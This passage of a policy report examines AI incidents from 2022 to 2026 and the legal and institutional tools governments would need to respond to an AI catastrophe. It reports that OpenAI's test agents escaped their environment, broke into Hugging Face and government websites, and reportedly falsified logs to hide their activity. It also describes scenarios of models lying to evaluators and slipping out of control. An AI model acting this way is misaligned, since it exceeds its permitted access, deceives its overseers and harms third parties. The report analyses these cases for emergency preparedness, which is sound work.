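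The cases are few, and several are not independent of one another. Two American statutes, a UN resolution and a war all followed from the attacks of September 11, 2001. The histories also cannot show what would have happened without a plan written beforehand. Congress would surely have passed some bank rescue in October 2008 without the April memo. At most, the memo helped the Treasury choose its first proposal faster and have an alternative in mind when it changed course. A stronger claim is possible for the 1986 treaties, because the experts had only four weeks and worked from guidelines that already covered both subjects.

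gabsherm concedes that the texts that win tend to come from inside government, which is the biggest difficulty for AI advocates. Hart, Rudman and the Solarium commissioners worked from outside the departments they wanted to change, but at the government's request. The people who came from universities and think tanks also depended on holding office. Warren was overseeing the bailout by the time Congress acted on her idea, and the advocates of war in Iraq were running the Pentagon. Based on these cases, an official with access to a minister has good reason to write a contingency plan. An advocacy group without that access should probably find a sponsor in office, or a seat on an official commission, well before the disaster.

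## What have AI incidents changed in policy so far?

AI incidents have changed what governments discuss and what companies promise, but they have produced very little new law. None of the incidents since late 2022 came near the threshold for an AI catastrophe, and no deaths from them have been reported. They can still serve as small tests of whether shocks make new policies possible and whether officials then turn to existing plans. If so, both effects should appear weakly after a small shock.

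### The window after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Voters and officials discovered the technology at the same time, and people worried about the most capable models saw a chance to get policy adopted. The release was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it caused no sudden harm.

Three main results followed within about a year. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share their safety test results. That week Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. In December 2023 EU negotiators agreed on duties for providers of general-purpose models, and these duties became part of the AI Act.

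The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of all three better than their content. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and governments were already drafting text on general-purpose AI in 2022, before the release. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for its reporting requirement, and on a risk framework that Congress had commissioned from NIST, the federal standards agency, before ChatGPT existed. Of the three, the institutes come closest to being a new idea that emerged from the policy window.

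The reversals began in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and a means of shutting models down. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. The EU kept its rules, and both institutes continued under names without the word "safety". The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

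In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) judged that the policy window had been too small for the rules campaigners wanted, which addressed abilities that models did not yet have. To win support, campaigners described vivid dangers, and the caveats in their reports got lost in short meetings and press coverage. Some officials concluded that AI-designed pathogens were an urgent threat. When evidence then suggested that current models posed little biological risk, the campaigners lost credibility. Such rules also impose immediate costs without visibly improving anyone's life. After the fight over SB 1047, opponents also knew one another and knew which arguments worked.

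Leicht thought campaigners should have put more effort into the institutes, which governments had founded with little resistance and whose advice would be influential at the next opportunity to make policy. He acknowledged that this view depends on dangers growing fairly smoothly, with medium-sized harms along the way that give people a second chance to act.

Two years later, his argument looks about half right. The medium-sized harms did arrive, in 2026, and CAISI was in place to test models when they did. But he was too pessimistic about binding law. Within ten months of his essay, California passed SB 53, which came from the same state senator who wrote SB 1047 and uses the same computing threshold as Biden's revoked order. The vetoed bill and the revoked order had both left wording that later legislators could reuse, much as Friedman would have expected.

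### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and briefed senior officials about it. Companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. Although no attack had taken place, the warnings unsettled an administration that had spent the previous year opposing AI rules.

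*May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an order on reviewing models before their release, then postponed it. In the same month, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called for a much stricter system, like the one for new medicines, in which a developer would have to prove a model safe before releasing it.

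*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that in early June the president signed an order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, it says, the administration banned access to Anthropic's Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. The administration lifted both restrictions at the end of June. The measures against Anthropic were export controls, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so officials had used a power designed mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals.

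Of the cases so far, this one most clearly links an event to policy. A demonstration and some private warnings led officials who had wanted no federal controls to impose severe ones within about two months. The voluntary process had a precedent in the CAISI agreements, but officials had no prepared procedure for the ban. Leicht and Phillips-Robins criticise the ban for its unknown standards, obscure rules and contested legal authority. They suspect that a company's relations with the White House mattered about as much as its safety measures.

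They draw a wider argument from the episode. Officials without a prepared process can only clamp down on whatever a developer has released or tolerate it. Arbitrary bans also discourage honesty, since executives who discover a dangerous ability in their next model may hesitate to tell a government that banned the last one. Mythos was also an easier case than some others would be, because software companies such as Mozilla used private access to find and repair their own flaws, and a few weeks' head start might have been enough. Defences against a biological threat would take far longer to build.

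By the end of July the administration had also opened Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led clearinghouse for repairing software flaws that AI models discover. It had sent companies a draft of the standards that the June order required. CAISI's director had left after three months. The government was better informed than in April, but it was again relying on companies to cooperate.

### The Hugging Face breach

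In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

Legislators introduced bills almost immediately after the breach. On 21 July Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on pre-release model testing and voluntary incident reporting. Two days later members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. To move that quickly, legislators must have done much of the work beforehand. The FRONTIER Act, for example, grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published on 4 June, which Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The breach may have affected when that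 bill was introduced, but it cannot have been the reason for writing it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down its most powerful systems after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it might not have applied to the breach that brought it attention. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend even a developer's internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

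In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither bill had become law by early December. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies wanting to slow down should do so themselves. Democrats were calling for action but also had a reason to wait, because they expected to control at least one chamber from January, WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported. Most members of Congress were also about to leave Washington until after the election.

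On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary. The letter came a week after OpenAI announced the breach, but its main concern was AI systems that build their successors, so the breach probably did more to attract readers than to motivate the letter.

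On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the promise that day. After further incidents, some involving government websites, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and three days later said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. The incidents clearly contributed to these costly decisions, but the companies can reverse them at any time. They may also need legal protection to maintain them, because four paying customers responded to the pledges with a proposed class action alleging that four developers had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

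**Investigations.** In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It sought documents on the recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the incidents seem to have widened an existing investigation.

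According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, leading House Democrats on the relevant committees asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can legally refuse, but from January those Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas. The House's new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus also plans to act as a rapid-response group that works out what caused an incident and informs Congress.

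In early September, California governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which sets one up for registering AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025, seventeen months before the breach, so the summer's incidents did not prompt them. As introduced, SB 813 would also have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The incidents may have made Newsom more willing to sign the bills, but it is impossible to tell from the dates alone, and he signed many other technology bills that month, on subjects from chatbots for children to data centres' water use.

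Both laws chiefly concern the people who check AI systems. Any duty on developers to have their systems checked has to come from elsewhere, such as the new Illinois law, which requires audits. But after a disaster, a state that already had certified evaluators could require audits without first deciding who was qualified to do them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out its four layers:

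- controls that monitor models during training and use, and that stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

The summer's incidents very likely influenced the text, given its wording about hacking and unintended access. People were also already discussing the idea of outside evaluators, and 17 days earlier two of the signatories had promised to admit them.

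The accord is voluntary. It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose who examines it and how. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by 31 January as well, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

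Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a hoax earlier in September, and he described the accord as a form of self-policing. It may therefore have worked partly as a substitute for legislation. Kingdon observed that policy windows close when officials feel they have dealt with a problem, and a signing ceremony with six technology leaders can easily create that feeling. But the accord could also make later legislation easier. If the auditors turn out to be competent and independent, a law could make their work compulsory, and companies would find it harder to argue that the requirement was unworkable.

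After the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". On 16 October three federal bodies published ten recommended practices, also voluntary, for managing incidents while developers train or test AI agents, including limits on the agents' access to tools and networks.

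### Australia and other governments

In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed government websites in Australia as well as the United States, and on 2 October it disclosed another Australian case. The breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, led to a parliamentary inquiry, which can recommend a law but cannot pass one.

In September 2024 the Australian government consulted on ten mandatory safeguards for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. It set them aside in December 2025 and chose to rely mainly on existing laws. Supporters of the safeguards can use the inquiry to propose them again. However, the safeguards were designed mostly for organisations that build or use AI in sensitive decisions, which is a different problem from a foreign company's agents getting out of a test environment.

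Twenty governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, and Washington and Beijing agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The call is a much weaker measure than the two treaties that followed Chernobyl.

### Which of these changes bind anyone?

Sorting the responses by legal force gives a clearer picture than sorting them by publicity.

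| Measure | What already existed | Link to the event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Defense Production Act and a federal risk framework | Strong | Binding until January 2025 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Draft AI Act of 2021 | ChatGPT made them stronger | Binding |
| Restrictions on Mythos, June 2026 | Export control law | Strong | Binding for a few weeks |
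| US review of models before release, June 2026 | CAISI agreements since 2024 | Strong | Voluntary |
| FTC subpoenas, October 2026 | An open investigation | Partial | Companies must respond |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | Bills from February 2025 | Weak | Rules for those who check AI |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Company pledges | Strong | Voluntary |

Every measure that compelled a developer to act rested on a statute or legislative proposal from before the event. The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November also had an earlier legal basis, since the Commission can back them with powers under the AI Act. Where officials had no such basis, they got promises. This favours gradual regulation, at least for small shocks, because laws passed in quiet years determine what officials can demand in the first weeks after an incident. The record also favours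 crisis preparation, because the one severe measure, the ban on Mythos, was the most improvised and among the shortest-lived.

Small shocks are an imperfect guide to large ones, because a hospital attack that killed sixty people would put legislators under a kind of pressure that an intrusion into a software platform does not. Also, by early December less than five months had passed since the breach, while the laws that followed the oil spill and SolarWinds each took well over a year.

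### The window after the midterms

Early in 2026, before Mythos, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) predicted when Congress would be most likely to act. Leicht expected deadlock until the November elections, because Democrats could get better terms and more credit by waiting. A short window would open once the new Congress was sworn in, when few members would still be content to have done nothing about AI. It would close as candidates began competing for the 2028 presidential nominations, probably in late 2027, because politicians gain little from settling an issue they are campaigning on. Leicht repeated the forecast that summer in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk.

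The first part of Leicht's prediction came true, but he seems to have underestimated the election. He expected general political noise to drown out most of the signal on AI. The NBC exit poll suggests it did not, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the poll combined AI and data centres, so voters angry about electricity bills and voters frightened by rogue agents would give the same answer. The result therefore reveals little about how much the incidents mattered.

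The window for legislation could open in January at the earliest, and members of Congress already have many proposals. Besides the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, they have bills or outlines on liability for hacking by AI agents, compulsory reporting of breaches and a ban on superintelligence. Companies are also preparing texts for when Congress wants one, and Anthropic has circulated a draft. Under it, the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by asking a court, and only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The draft would also override SB 53. Safety campaigners complained that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would revise the part on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

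The votes are harder to find, because Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster, and neither chamber will have a veto-proof majority. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) concludes that Congress will be able to investigate, fund, delay and decline, but probably not to set a different AI policy without the president's signature. Leicht thought Trump would sign a bill if both parties agreed on it, because a veto would embarrass Vice President JD Vance in his bid for the presidency. Trump's conduct since then makes that less likely. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. But he reversed himself on Mythos within two weeks.

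Democrats also disagree among themselves on issues including licensing and liability. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Trahan may go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, which would make it harder to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

One AI measure had momentum in early December, but none of the incidents above had caused it. After reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been close to a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, members of both parties pressed to add chip export limits to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department had already issued an interim rule in November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Much of the language under discussion for the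 defence bill came from bills already before Congress. Unlike the agent incidents, the scandal involved a foreign rival that both parties distrust, and it came weeks before a must-pass bill was due.

So far, the incidents have raised attention more than they have created an opportunity to pass legislation in Congress. Mythos created an opening for policy change in the executive branch, but officials had partly closed it by July. If a law passes in 2027, its supporters will probably credit the incidents involving rogue agents, but Leicht's forecast never depended on an incident.

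Leicht warned that a Congress eager to act would bargain away careful provisions, and that a separate set of clever rules for frontier models would be among the first to go. He advised people drafting such rules now to tie them to issues voters already cared about. Child safety rules, for instance, could include tests for deception and flattery in chatbots, since the same tendencies matter in more powerful systems.

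Negotiators may not have much time. If Congress took as long to pass a law prompted by the Hugging Face breach as it did to pass the reporting law after SolarWinds, it would finish in October 2027. Leicht expects the presidential campaign to end the opportunity to legislate at about that time.

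## What would a government need in place to respond to an AI catastrophe?

A government would need to learn of the disaster early. It would also need an official with the legal power to stop an AI system, experts who can work out what the system did, and some practice working with the companies involved. American governments have some means of learning about a disaster early and some of the necessary expertise. But they have no clear power to make a developer suspend a model during a domestic emergency, and they have rarely rehearsed such an emergency with the companies.

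To follow the hospital attack through each stage, suppose that the first signs appeared the night before the break-in and that some of the attackers' AI agents later turned up on hijacked computers in China.

### Who finds out first?

On Sunday night the developer's monitoring software flags a dozen accounts that are using its model to probe hospital software. An analyst blocks two of them and leaves a note for the morning shift. Nobody is hurt yet, and SB 53 does not require the developer to tell anyone. The act, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), limits the duty to four kinds of "critical safety incident":

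- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

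Only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs, and it would not cover criminals misusing a model that follows their instructions. New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories. Officials may therefore never hear about near misses, which could warn them without anyone being harmed. The Hugging Face breach is a borderline case because nobody was hurt. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a report that the agents falsified logs to hide their activity, which might satisfy the deception clause. But OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, and its lawyers could have argued that the exception for tests applied.

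By Monday noon patients are in danger, so a shorter deadline may apply. Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attack still has to fit one of the law's four definitions of an incident, and the developer's lawyers could spend the first day deciding whether it does. New York leaves less room for delay because its 72-hour limit starts once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

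| Rule | Who reports | Main recipient | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same group, if their models are available in New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
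| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the act; the code adds fixed limits, starting at two days | Act in force; code voluntary |

In both American states, the 24-hour report can go to the police or another public safety agency, so it does not have to reach the office that handles AI reports.

Developers can follow the European code to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says that the code gives developers two days to report "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. If a cyberattack disabled hospitals, a developer might claim the longer limit because the hospitals would eventually recover. The code also does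 not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a company's lawyers one less reason to withhold it.

These duties all fall on developers. DWT points out that the RAISE Act leaves out companies that only use, host or build on somebody else's model. The cloud company that rents servers to the attackers so has no duty under the Act, though it may be the first to notice strange traffic. Officials will probably learn of the attack when hospitals start turning ambulances away. They still won't have the developer's information, such as which accounts took part and whether the attackers have opened new ones.

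The powers of the office that receives a report also limit how useful it is. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report, and it or the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies (DWT 2025). But the required information, though enough to open a case, is too little to help contain an attack. The developer has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York will require the same four things, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

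New York's office could ask for more, because the act lets it write rules. The largest developers must also give it a named contact for government inquiries. Fines for failing to report start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The EU's AI Office can do the most with a report, because it can use its powers under the AI Act to follow up.

### Who can order a system to stop?

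By Monday afternoon officials want to cut the attackers off. The developer can close accounts within minutes and would normally be glad to. A legal order matters when cooperation is not enough:

- The developer denies that its model is involved.
- Stopping the attack would mean withdrawing the model from thousands of paying customers.
- The model is running on computers outside the developer's control, because somebody stole the weights or the developer published them.

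In the last case, the order has to go to a cloud company or data centre. Officials might try several existing emergency powers, but legislators wrote all of them for other purposes.

| Power | What it allows | Difficulty in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Restricting foreign access to a technology | The attackers and their victims may all be in California |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | Blocking transactions that involve foreign interests, once the president declares an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad |
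| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Giving government orders priority and collecting information from industry | Congress meant it to increase production, so using it to halt a service would be a stretch |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing radio stations in a disaster, and wire networks in war or under threat of war | Congress had broadcasting and telephones in mind |
| Emergency directives from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Making civilian federal agencies disconnect risky software | They do not bind private companies |
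| California Emergency Services Act | Using the state's full police powers in a declared emergency, which can include cyberterrorism | Untested against an AI developer, and of little use outside the state |

Lawyers could probably stretch one of these to fit, as the June restrictions on Mythos suggest. But a data-centre manager who doubts that an order is legal may wait for advice while the attack continues. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would each give a federal department an explicit power, but neither has passed.

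Investigators could also get a warrant to delete malicious code from American computers that the hospital attackers have hijacked. The FBI did this in April 2021 for hundreds of private computers that hackers had entered through Microsoft's Exchange email software. But that operation came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the hack, which would be too late for the hospital patients, who die within four days.

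Britain has a more suitable law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption of health services. The regulations can ban specified activities and requisition property. They must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can strike them down. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use these powers even during COVID-19, so it is unclear how well they would work in an emergency. Ministers could use them to close a data centre in Britain, but the powers would do little about a model running on servers abroad.

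The European Commission can restrict an AI model or withdraw it from the market, but this power suits cases where it has weeks to request documents, run tests and give reasons. A same-day order to a single data centre would probably have to come from a national government.

### How could an emergency power be written?

Legislators drafting emergency powers over AI could borrow from electricity and aviation law, under which companies obey an order first and contest it afterwards, on a short deadline. Once the president has declared a grid security emergency, the US Energy Secretary can order protective measures for up to 15 days at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately. The airline can appeal to a separate board, which has five days to decide whether the emergency justified immediate action and 60 days to settle the case.

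**Triggers.** SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would make a poor trigger for a shutdown order because it depends on how much human oversight the model had, which nobody would know at the start of an incident. A better trigger would rest on facts that officials can establish within hours. For example, the law could allow an order when there is a serious threat to life or to an essential service, there are reasonable grounds to believe that a named AI system is contributing to it, and the company has not shown that it can stop the harm itself. The government could then act without first establishing whether a gang or the model was in charge.

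**Scope.** The order should be as narrow as will work, starting with particular accounts and extending to a capability, the whole model or a data centre only if necessary. Some hospitals may be using the same model to transcribe notes or schedule operations, so switching it off everywhere could hurt patients the attack had not harmed. The order should also require the company to keep its logs and an exact copy of the model, because stopping the attack could otherwise destroy the evidence of how it happened.

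Officials can abuse emergency powers, and time limits make that abuse harder to sustain. One official's signature might be enough for an emergency order lasting 72 hours. After that, the official would have to publish reasons and renew the order every 15 days, up to a final limit that only the legislature could extend.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would make the Commerce Department go to court before blocking a model. This protects companies better against arbitrary orders, but officials would have to prove their case when they have the least evidence. Judges already approve urgent search warrants by telephone, so the delay might be only a few hours if a court kept a duty judge and a technical adviser available. Without such arrangements, letting officials block the model immediately and holding a hearing within days seems safer for the people at risk.

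### Who can tell what the model did?

Before signing such an order, an official needs to know what to switch off. The developer's engineers know the model best, but their employer may face lawsuits over it. AI security institutes could provide a second opinion. The American institute, CAISI, and its British counterpart already test models under agreements with developers, so they may know a model's abilities before an attack begins. They could also give the model a copy of the hospital network and see how much of the attack it carries out alone. This would help officials judge whether a criminal gang is using the model or the model is acting by itself.

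Both institutes were set up by officials rather than by statute, and their main work is testing and research. A crisis mandate would give an institute several further duties:

- keep a technical officer on call at all hours;
- hold standing agreements that give its staff access to a developer's models and logs during an emergency;
- send staff with security clearances to the developer or the victim;
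- deliver a first written assessment within a day, with a statement of how confident it is.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 partly addressed incident response. Under the plan, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, would help incorporate AI into the methods and equipment of incident-response teams, including "fly-away kits" that a team can carry to a victim. But the plan mostly adapted existing cyber teams. In a large American cyberattack, the FBI leads the investigation, CISA helps the victims and the intelligence agencies supply information. The developer of a misused model is neither a victim nor a straightforward suspect, so the government would have to decide in advance which agency deals with the developer.

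In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how well the federal government could detect and handle three emergencies. In one, a company uses its new model to speed up its AI research tenfold, and the model improves until nobody can control it. In another, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. For each emergency, Wasil and colleagues described how officials might detect and respond to it, then looked for gaps.

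The first scenario shows why reporting rules alone might fail. The company's tests reveal dangerous abilities, but evaluators would not know if the model were lying to them. Managers carry on because they fear a less careful competitor will overtake them. Some worried employees might alert the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained operators, inspectors inside the companies, a federal AI emergency unit, written plans with triggers, and regular drills.

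Some of this has happened since. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised to admit outside evaluators. The Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing to the emergency unit, but its first job is a 120-day assessment. The scenarios were illustrations, so they cannot show how likely such an emergency is or whether the recommendations would work. The July breach made one element less speculative, because agents got out of a company's test environment.

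### What can exercises reveal?

A written plan can fail for reasons that only practice reveals, as Britain's did during WannaCry. The usual way to practise is a tabletop exercise, in which officials and company staff talk through a scripted crisis while an organiser feeds them new information.

CISA held the first federal exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, and a second later that year. In January 2025 it published a playbook, based on the results, on how companies and agencies can share information about such incidents. Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook gives nobody the power to shut down a model.

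*Infinite Potential* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, draws lessons from a more severe exercise. Players took the roles of the president's senior security advisers during cyberattacks of unknown origin that turned out to involve AI. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they thought a foreign state, a human group or an AI system acting alone was responsible. The same problem would arise in the hospital case, so it makes sense for the runbook to start with steps that are right under any of these explanations, such as isolating the hospital networks, closing the accounts and saving the logs.

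In an exercise based on the hospital attack, the organiser could call the developer's emergency number at 3 a.m. and time the answer, or ask a state lawyer to produce a valid order within two hours. Halfway through, the organiser could reveal that the hospitals depend on the model they are about to lose. Players tend to behave better than they would in a real crisis, when they would be tired and worried about being sued, but an exercise can still easily reveal basic failures such as an unanswered telephone.

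### How would companies and agencies know one another's plans?

The developer, the cloud company, the hospitals and the state may each have a sensible plan that fails when combined with the others. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that leading developers have published their conditions for tightening their own safeguards, but not how they would respond to a crisis that involves others. Those involved would then have the important conversations for the first time during the emergency. A 2025 RAND report on loss of control offers an emergency response framework, but Mengesha thinks such work does not explain how organisations can rely on one another's responses.

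Mengesha's answer is a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of crisis scenarios and specifies the harm in each.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies file "if-then" plans in a standard form. Each plan states the threshold for acting, the action, and the money or staff set aside for it.
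3. The authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. Drills and real incidents show which plans worked, and the panel revises the scenarios.

In the hospital case, the developer might file a plan to close the attackers' accounts within an hour and ask the cloud company to freeze their servers. The cloud company's plan might require a court order first. The state might write its plan expecting the developer to explain the situation to the hospitals, while the developer expects the state to do it. Comparing the plans would reveal the delay and the missing message before anyone was in danger, even though each plan looks reasonable on its own. The scenarios could be public, but the authority would have to restrict access to the plans because attackers could use them.

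Companies would need a reason to take part. Mengesha argues that they underinvest in this kind of readiness because they bear the cost while everyone benefits, and suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Regulators could adjust audits and capital requirements to match the quality of a company's plans.

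An agency can offer lighter regulation as an incentive only if it has rules to relax, and the US federal government has few binding rules for frontier developers. This incentive could also backfire if a company with an impressive emergency plan were allowed to take less care in preventing emergencies. With bonds, somebody would have to decide whether the trigger had been met, which could take months in the hospital case.

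Mengesha acknowledges other weaknesses. The scenarios could be too narrow or too broad, organisations could file plans they cannot carry out, and a completed file could create false confidence. Regulated companies might also persuade the panel to leave out awkward threats. Some of the evidence is also indirect. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which people cooperated less when they did not know where a dangerous threshold lay. Companies could use a registry to learn each other's plans, but not to find such a threshold.

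A small registry would avoid many of these problems. Mengesha says it needs only a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer for the plans and regular tabletop exercises. California's Office of Emergency Services or CAISI could try one with a handful of companies and hospitals without waiting for Congress. Mengesha considers a global registry unrealistic for now and would start with domestic or bilateral ones that could be connected later.

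Other dangerous fields already have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization by a fixed deadline, and the IAEA has a standard scale for rating nuclear accidents. With a similar scale for AI, a state official could tell Washington how serious the hospital attack was without first defining terms.

### How has China planned for AI emergencies?

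On Tuesday, investigators find some of the attackers' agents on hijacked computers in China. American officials now need help from the Chinese government, which has its own plans.

China has written AI into its general emergency system. Zhang and colleagues report that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding.

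A national standards committee, TC260, applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they advise companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. This gives Chinese companies and officials much of the common vocabulary that Mengesha wants. But the guidelines are not binding. Zhang and colleagues add that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures against catastrophes remain underdeveloped.

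Their own proposal is mostly about prevention. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities. They compare these measures to building codes that require fire resistance, rather than to fire escapes. The proposal fits the first two phases of the four-phase system and would do little for hospitals already under attack.

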